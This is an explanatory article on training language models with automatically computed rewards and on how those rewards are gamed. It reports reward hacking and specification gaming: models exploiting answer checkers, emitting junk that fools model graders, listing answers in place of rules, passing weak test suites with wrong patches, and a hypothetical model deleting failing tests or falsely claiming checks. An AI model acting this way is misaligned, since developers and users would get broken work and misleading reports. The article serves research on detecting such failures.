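# Training language models on automatically computed rewards, and how those rewards are gamed

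## Reinforcement learning for language models and the meaning of a proxy reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring its behaviour. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour with a high reward more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. The reward can come from people, who compare pairs of answers so that a second neural network, the reward model, can learn to predict which answer they would prefer. It can also come from a program that scores the result without human judgment, for example by comparing a final answer with a known one, running code against tests, scoring a forecast once the event has happened, or calculating what a trade earned.

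Training a model on the result of an automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from a 2024 project that the researcher Nathan Lambert worked on. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that the core idea is close to the standard definition of reinforcement learning, and credits OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as the first models successfully trained this way. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

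### One training step

One example prompt in Lambert's textbook is "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model in training answers it several times. Researchers call this model the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible output. The policy picks each word partly by chance, so its answers vary. Each attempt is called a rollout. For this prompt, a rollout is a few lines of reasoning that end in a boxed number, but for an agent working on a code base, it might be a long sequence of commands and edits.

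A verifier, the program that checks outputs, then searches the text for the box, extracts the number and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not on how the policy reached it.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts and two of them end in 77. The training algorithm has to turn those eight rewards into a direction of change. A popular way to do it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained another network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with its siblings. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

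$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in its group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing rollout therefore gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing rollout gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

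The update multiplies each advantage by a direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and the gradient term is the direction to move them to make rollout $y_i$ more probable after prompt $x$. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. GRPO also clips the calculation, so that a rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has shifted far enough in the intended direction. The loop then repeats with new prompts and rollouts from the updated policy.

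DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts. The company skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked examples. The reward depended on whether the answer was right (it matched the reference answer in mathematics or passed test cases in code) and whether the reasoning was inside the required tags. Over the run, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

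The size of the push depends on how many siblings passed:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none failed |

If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. The algorithm can therefore strengthen only what the policy already does some of the time.

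A lone pass, however, gets the largest advantage in the table. Lambert attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail. Some researchers have proposed omitting the division, which would give the two passes in the example +0.75 and the six fails −0.25. But this would also weaken the signal from the hardest prompts, where one success in many attempts may be what the policy should learn from.

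That argument assumes the lone pass is a real success, but the formula has no way to verify this. Suppose one of the two passing rollouts wrongly counted 1 as a prime, which should have given 78, but then made an addition error of one and answered 77. It gets +1.73, the same as the rollout with sound arithmetic. Because GRPO in this form gives every word of a rollout the same advantage, the update makes both mistakes a little more likely. If the designers wanted correct reasoning, this rollout is an accepted error, meaning an output that passes the verifier but fails the intended task. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but that requires a way to judge individual steps, which an answer key does not provide.

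### The KL penalty

Left alone, the loop will move the policy wherever reward lies. Developers who train on human feedback usually add a restraint, a deduction that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence "KL penalty":

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

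The objective is the average reward of outputs sampled from the current policy, minus a penalty for outputs that the policy is now more likely to produce than the reference model was. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the reference model passes the prime-number prompt a quarter of the time, and training only removes the failures, the trained model always passes and its divergence from the reference is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Average reward rises from 0.25 to 1. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, which would make the penalty in the formula above about 0.055. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, which would make it about 0.0014. With coefficients this small, the penalty does little to offset a pass-or-fail reward, at least for behaviour that the reference model already shows fairly often. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps,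 so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement.

The penalty is also limited because it measures distance from the reference model, which has no fixed relation to distance from what the designers want. If a quarter of the reference model's outputs passed by a trick, moving all the probability onto the trick would incur the same penalty of 1.39 as moving it onto honest solutions.

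Many developers have since dropped the penalty when training on verifiable rewards. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as trained without it. In a recipe for command-line agents that Lambert helped to write, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, and the final version set $\beta$ to zero. Even without the penalty, the policy tends to settle on high-reward behaviour near where it began, because it learns from its own samples; Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in support. But this closeness only measures similarity to the old model, and behaviour that games the reward can be as close to that model as a real skill.

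### Proxy reward and intended goal

The prime-number verifier gives a reward when the model writes the string 77 in a box. Its designers presumably wanted a model that can add up primes. The intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not anything measures it, and the proxy reward is the quantity that training maximises in its place. In most runs the two improve together for much of training, which is why people use proxies.

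The standard example of a proxy reward diverging from the intended goal comes from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei's team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

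The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Nothing malfunctioned here. The game counted points correctly and the algorithm maximised them. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss the same boat and put the fault in the specification of the task. They treat the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a payment for steps on the way to a goal, added because payment at the finish alone makes learning slow. Such payments can change which behaviour earns the most, and in CoastRunners they did. On points, circling beats finishing; on the intended goal,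 finishing beats circling. (A reversal of this kind between two policies is what Skalse and colleagues (2022) made the formal definition of a hackable reward, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies to language models.)

Rewarding the final outcome does not reliably prevent gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without any stacking. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the red block to be aligned with the blue one. Such conditions are easy to overlook until someone has seen the failure.

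A weaker learner might never have found the lagoon. It might have roughly followed the course, hit some targets and finished, and the score would have looked like a good measure of racing. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a poorer one lands closer to what the designer meant. So a reward that has worked well with one model gives limited assurance that it will work with a stronger one.

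The freedom that let the boat circle also makes outcome rewards useful. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on how its model reasoned, hoping it would find methods that human examples would not have taught, and the competition scores suggest that this worked. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as move 37, the unplanned play by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference depends on the designers' purpose, and the reward includes only the part of that purpose that someone managed to specify.

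### Reward hacking, specification gaming and over-optimisation

Writers on the subject use three terms that overlap.

Specification gaming is the broadest term. It means meeting the stated measure of success without achieving its purpose, and it does not require training. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. A language model that is no longer being trained also games the specification if a user asks it to make the tests pass and it deletes a failing test.

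In reward hacking, training raises the proxy reward while the intended goal gains nothing or suffers. The update rule makes whatever produced the reward more frequent, including errors that were accepted by accident. Reward hacking begins once training has made such errors regular, so a single accepted error in a group of eight does not qualify.

Over-optimisation occurs when optimising the proxy during a training run first improves the true objective and then, past some point, makes it worse. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model keeps improving at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Stopping training earlier would have prevented over-optimisation, but it might not help a model that hacked its reward from the first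 steps.

The boat both gamed its specification and hacked its reward. Whether it also over-optimised the reward depends on whether the agent had been getting better at racing before it found the lagoon, but OpenAI's account describes only the agent's final behaviour.

For language models, the dispute is over how far this applies to rewards that a program computes. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and gives this as one reason the KL penalty now plays a smaller part. But he also reports reward hacking in large training runs on verifiable tasks, with models "exploiting graders, test harnesses, and tools" instead of solving the problem. These observations are compatible, because a check that is harder to fool than a reward model can still be exploited by a stronger policy over millions of rollouts, with little or no penalty for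 drifting from the reference model. The risk for a particular program-computed reward therefore depends on where it can differ from the goal and what behaviour training produces in those cases.

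## Human-feedback rewards and automatically computed rewards compared

Human-feedback training (RLHF) uses a reward model's score as the reward, while an outcome reward comes from a program or an event. Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* points out that much the same algorithms can train on either. The important differences are therefore how developers obtain the reward and what it leaves out.

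### The human-feedback pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

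The team fitted a reward model to these pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect the numbers to the rankings, the team used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$\text{probability} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

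The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \log\big(1+e^{-d}\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does prefer it and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Training on all the pairs produces a network that can score outputs no person has read.

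The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A reward model therefore has no built-in standard for what is good enough. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a pair is often only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. If both are wrong, an answer checker would give both 0.

In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 new prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that GRPO later simplified, then raised the probability of high-scoring outputs, with a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time.

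The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. By this measure, the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would. But it reflected what users wanted only indirectly, because the raters whose choices it predicted had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

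### From Tülu 3 to coding agents

Researchers trained language models on checkable answers before the method had its present name. Lambert traces the idea to a 2022 method called STaR, which used known answers to select useful reasoning, and to later work that used code execution and theorem provers. These projects were small by later standards, or their models improved at mathematics or coding but got worse at other tasks.

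*Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, gave RLVR its name. The team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that code could check, such as writing in lower case. Lambert recalls that the working name was "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which the team changed because "ground truth" suggests one stored answer, while a checking function can accept many correct outputs.

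At first the team used the method as a final step, after preference training. The smaller of the two main models rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the larger stayed at 93.5%.

Two months later, DeepSeek made training on automatic checks the main stage. The long training run without worked examples produced R1-Zero, which solved competition problems but wrote poorly and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, the version meant for general use, the company added conversational examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage.

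DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering at the time because the evaluations took too long to run. Developers have since extended outcome rewards to longer tasks. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes research and coding agents trained from start to finish over many turns of interaction. Lambert now calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of training for leading models, and adds that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still receive a lot of human-feedback training. Developers therefore usually combine the two kinds of reward.

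### Cost, noise, coverage and errors

| | Human-feedback reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The preference that a network predicts raters would have | Whether an output passed a check, or how an event turned out |
| Cost per label | About $1 to over $10 for a human comparison | Computing time, plus the work of preparing answers or tests |
| Delay | Weeks for new comparisons, moments for a reward-model score | Moments for an answer match, longer for a test suite, possibly months for a forecast |
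| Noise | Raters often disagree | None in a fixed check, a great deal in a market return |
| Coverage | Any output that people can compare | Tasks with a checkable result |
| Upper limit | What raters can recognise as better | What the check can confirm |
| Typical error | High scores for unfamiliar outputs, or for habits that please raters | The same kind of wrong output passes every time |

The prices for human feedback are Lambert's estimates for 2026. A small contract for comparisons costs around $500,000 and delivers data over about six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the first batches. Paying people $1 to judge each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have cost $5.3 million. DeepSeek estimated the computing cost of that training at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Because human judgments are so expensive, RLHF developers pay people only for the data that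 trains the reward model, then use that model to score the rollouts.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) says that verifiable rewards eliminate the subjectivity and data-collection cost of human feedback. This is a fair description of each additional label, which takes only computing time, but someone still has to supply the answer key or write the tests, and that person decides what counts as correct. Checks can also be slow. DeepSeek had to run its rule-based scoring in parallel with other stages to avoid delaying training.

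Human labels can be noisy even when raters are careful. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement among raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Many of the outputs they compared were close in quality and had no clear right answer. A fixed program gives the same output the same score every time, but that score can still be inaccurate.

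Human feedback covers many more tasks than automatically computed rewards. In the InstructGPT prompt data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customer requests. Classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%. Those figures predate coding agents, but open-ended tasks such as writing a condolence letter still have no correct answer to check against.

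The two kinds of reward have different upper limits. Judging is usually easier than producing, so RLHF can take a model beyond what its raters could write. For example, a rater who could never write a good sonnet can often pick the better of two. But RLHF has more trouble taking a model beyond what its raters can judge. If two long proofs look equally convincing to a rater, the comparison gives almost no information about which is valid. A proof checker can reward the valid one even if nobody on the team can follow it. DeepSeek's report accordingly predicts that machines will surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard the task is for people.

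The two kinds of reward also fail in different ways. Raters tend to favour long answers, certain formats and agreement with their own views, and a reward model trained on their comparisons learns these preferences too. As the policy changes during training, it can also start to produce outputs unlike any the raters compared, and the reward model's scores for those outputs are unreliable. Developers respond by collecting new comparisons of the current model's outputs. Lambert cites 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

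Mistakes are easier to locate in a reward program than in a reward model. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a function that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number, and the program tests it on 0, 1 and 10. The sample solution calls itself twice for every number above 1, which takes 177 calls for the tenth number but about 41 billion for the fiftieth. It still passes the tests, as would every rollout that used the same method. A timed test on the fiftieth number would catch this slow method, whereas no one can find a line in a reward model that makes it overvalue long answers. However, outsiders often cannot inspect the program. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that developers who release a research agent typically do not include a runnable specification of its reward.

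### The argument that rules are harder to game

DeepSeek used rules to compute rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also wanted to avoid retraining the reward model, because retraining would have used more computing power and complicated the pipeline.

The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that over about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while the policy's success rate on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces fell. This is good evidence that a policy can get more reward while becoming less skilled. It is weaker evidence that rule-based rewards are better than neural reward models in general, because DeepSeek had trained this reward model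 to measure helpfulness, not programming skill. A network trained to judge code might have failed more slowly or in some other way.

In a more direct comparison on school mathematics, the Tülu 3 team found that training on the answer check alone worked better than also using a reward model's score, which seemed to add noise.

The way rules assign rewards is another reason to expect them to hold up better. A reward model scores any text, and some other text would usually score higher, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by producing text for which the scores mean little. A pass-or-fail check gives no extra reward once an output passes, so a policy that can solve the problem legitimately has little to gain from searching further. The protection is weaker on problems the policy cannot solve, where a trick that passes gets the full reward.

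A correct answer can still come from faulty reasoning, as in the prime-number example, so *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, a chapter of university lecture notes, goes too far in stating that verifiable rewards eliminate "the proxy problem entirely". The Tülu 3 team also observed over-optimisation with its own checks. When it weakened the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from its starting point, the average score across a wider set of evaluations typically fell.

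### What a correct result leaves out

The main objection to outcome rewards is that people want an answer to be honest, lawful and clear, and to do no damage elsewhere, as well as to be correct. These qualities don't affect the reward unless a developer adds a test for them. For example, if a model is rewarded according to the return on a share it recommends, it gets the same reward whether it used published accounts or stolen documents.

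An automatically computed reward can make a model less honest even when the check works perfectly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess gets 0.1 on average and "I don't know" gets nothing, so training favours the guess. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists side effects that researchers have observed, including less willingness to abstain, poorer calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) and drift away from instructions. It still describes the method as effective for tasks with checkable answers. Some developers add separate rewards for citing evidence or for declining to answer when appropriate.

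Language mixing in DeepSeek's model is a clear example of what can happen when a reward omits a quality. The answer check did not measure whether a reader could follow the reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, but coding scores fell slightly, so a reward for correct answers alone would have favored the less readable output.

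The final stage of R1's training, which introduced the preference-based rewards, raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose only from 78.1 to 79.8, so most of the improvement was in areas that a mathematics check doesn't measure. But some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect the judging method, because an AI model scores that test by comparing answers, and DeepSeek had also used an AI model's comparisons to build its helpfulness reward.

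A human rater may notice a false claim or a harmful suggestion. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors who evaluated outputs to flag invented facts and harmful advice. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But raters may not penalise a fault they notice. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the raters who produced OpenAI's training data put helpfulness first. OpenAI asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluations. It also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out that a single number combines a rater's judgements of honesty, tone, format and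 length, so a policy can make up for a loss of honesty with a more pleasing style.

### Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, which a language model uses to score each output. Lambert gives an example for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules. One requires exactly five artifacts, which a short program could almost check. Another requires "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which is as much a matter of taste as any human rating.

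Rubrics therefore extend automatic scoring to tasks without an answer key, and they make at least part of the standard explicit. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the policy still learns to satisfy the rubric as the training judge applies it, which can differ from what the rubric's writer wanted.

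AI judges can also replace the people in the RLHF pipeline. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, and developers train on its choices as they would on human ones. DeepSeek did something similar for helpfulness. Its earlier model, V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. DeepSeek describes the resulting reward as capturing human preferences, although it came from another model's judgments.

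An AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data has low noise and high bias. The difference matters for gaming because random errors partly cancel over many comparisons, while a consistent bias always pushes the policy in the same direction. Asking V3 four times reduces the random error but would not remove a bias that appears every time. An AI judge covers nearly as many tasks as a human rater, but its errors can be as repeatable as a program's.

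### One bug under different rewards

Suppose an online shop's software crashes when it calculates the average item price in an empty basket, because it divides by zero. A developer writes a test that expects the answer 0 and asks a model to fix the bug. One patch returns 0 if the basket is empty. Another catches every error in the function and returns 0. The second patch would also hide a corrupted price or a lost database connection, and the shop might not find out for months.

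If the remaining tests cover only ordinary baskets, both patches pass and earn the same reward. The test suite does reliably reject a patch that still crashes, however well the model explains it. But the tests don't evaluate the explanation, so a model loses no reward for falsely claiming to have checked the database code.

A reward model fitted to programmers' comparisons could distinguish the two patches if the raters had read code carefully and marked down this kind of shortcut. It could also favour a patch that doesn't work but is tidy and has a confident summary, since nobody runs the code to produce the score. The score depends on what the raters noticed about bugs in other code, perhaps months earlier.

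A rubric item such as "does not suppress unrelated errors" would give the judge a reason to mark down the catch-all patch, provided that someone thought to include it and the judge understood the code. Together, this rubric and the test suite would cover both the crash and the hidden errors.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tried a combination of this kind for software-engineering agents, using both rubric scores and verifiable rewards to choose which of the agents' attempts to train on. The resulting agents showed more of the desired working habits and fewer of the undesired ones, and did better on the test set. The judge had to be good at verification but did not need to be an expert programmer. The paper left the use of these scores in reinforcement learning to future work. Selecting attempts this way puts less pressure on a judge than thousands of reinforcement-learning updates would,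 because a policy under continued training can keep moving towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

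## What answer checkers, test suites and rubrics fail to catch

A verifier can accept an output that fails the intended task or reject one that does what the designers wanted. How often it makes each error depends on which part of the output it reads and what it compares that part with.

### Answer matching

An answer checker tests only the final answer, so it accepts a response that reaches the right string through faulty reasoning, guessing or copying. It also rejects correct answers written in a form that its matching rules do not cover. For example, it may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 0.5π radians with 90°.

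Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both kinds of error for three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, had language models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each final answer matched the reference. On answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of what each checker accepted was correct, so the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that should have been rejected, was below 1%. But GPT-4o, like the checkers, compared only final answers, so this figure leaves out right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

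Wrong rejections were much more common. The checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on one of the harder problem sets. The rate was higher for stronger models, because they solved problems whose answers were harder to compare by rule. On a set of general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers. In a GRPO group where some rollouts pass, a correct answer that the checker rejects gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one, so training makes it less likely.

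### Model-based answer checkers

A developer can instead ask a language model whether two answers are equivalent. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong checker of this kind is very important when the answers are hard to verify. But the checker reads text written by the policy, and the policy can learn to write text that misleads it.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by having a small language model recheck the answers that rules had rejected. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO using different checkers and averaged its best scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The average was 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model added as the second checker.

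The team next fine-tuned that small model to check answers. On labelled examples that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to produce single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. The best score during the run was 55.6, barely above the score with the rules alone.

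The labelled examples were models' real attempts at the problems, so accuracy on them was a poor guide to how the checker would treat junk. The combined design made this worse because the second checker accepted junk that the rules had rejected.

Huang and colleagues also tested a range of checkers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. The ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter checker accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, although nothing had gone wrong when they trained with it. They suggest that the policy they trained was too weak to exploit this flaw, in which case the successful run is limited evidence that the checker is safe. Larger checkers usually accepted fewer deceptive answers, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 37.8% of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive explanation.

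The most robust checkers gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to influence the verdict. When they trained with one of these checkers, the checker's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. This test also used only one policy, with 7 billion parameters.

### Rules that only fit the examples

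Some tasks have too many correct answers to list, so the verifier runs the output and checks the result. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle of this type. The model reads a description of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks that it gives each one the correct label.

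A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. The prompt asks for the underlying pattern, so the list is a wrong answer that the check accepts. Some models wrote the list openly, while others put the names inside something that looked like a rule.

To distinguish rules from lists of specific trains, Helff and colleagues scored each output twice, first on the original trains and then with the trains and cars renamed. Every colour and other property stayed the same. A rule about red cars passes both checks, but a list passes only the first because the trains it names no longer exist in the second. The researchers counted each such case as a shortcut.

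They gave each model 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. These are some of the results for the 250 hardest:

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
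| GPT-5 Nano | Presumably | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Presumably not | 2% | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of these puzzles and found a real rule for only 3%. Under the usual verifier, it would therefore have scored about 77%, well above GPT-5's 50%. More reasoning effort led GPT-5 Mini to find more real rules and also to take more shortcuts.

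None of the eight models without RLVR took a shortcut at any level. This only partly supports Helff and colleagues' conclusion that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, because the two OLMo-3 models had RLVR and took no shortcuts either, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. OLMo-3.1 is more informative, because it had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 for longer and took 13 shortcuts over the 1,000 puzzles.

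The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the usual verifier and the other on the renamed trains. Under the usual verifier, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original trains kept rising while the score on the renamed trains levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy rewarded on the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. So the verifier's weakness caused the shortcut in this model, although the experiment covers only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

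### Test suites

A test suite can accept wrong code if the code fails only on inputs that nobody chose to test. The program that runs the tests can also have weaknesses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that a verifier can reward wrong code if it runs only the tests the policy can see, or if it treats printed text as proof of a correct result.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The verifier applies a model's patch and runs only the test files that the project's developers added or changed with their own fix. As *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out, a patch can therefore pass while breaking behaviour that those files do not cover.

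The conference slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026) give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A correct fix had to convert a database password to text before handing it to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how many tasks have such gaps. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write, in up to three rounds, patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass the project's tests. At least one patch passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (reported as 28.5%), nine of them in the first round. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a single attempt per task succeeded on 4 of 16.

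The sample is too small and narrow to support Rajan's reading that at least 28.5% of the whole benchmark is hackable. With 14 successes in 49 tasks, the statistical uncertainty alone runs from about 18% to 42%, and the sample covered only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. A success also meant only that the tests passed, so the count depends on Claude's patches actually being wrong.

The figure also describes what a model can get past the tests when asked to try, which may differ from what a policy does in training. To connect the two, Rajan analyzed 134 submissions to the benchmark's public leaderboard. With human difficulty ratings held constant, they scored about 14 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks. Weak tests that let wrong patches through could explain the gap, but those tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings missed. All 134 comparisons use the same 49 tasks, so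 adding more submissions does little to settle which explanation is right.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many passing patches contain ordinary mistakes. They audited SWE-Gym, a training set built in a similar way to SWE-bench, using 1,854 different passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model that they had not yet trained on the tasks. A patch counted as an accepted error only if two language models judged it wrong and a script then showed that it broke something that worked in both the original code and the developers' fix. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were accepted errors, and another 37.3% were of uncertain status.

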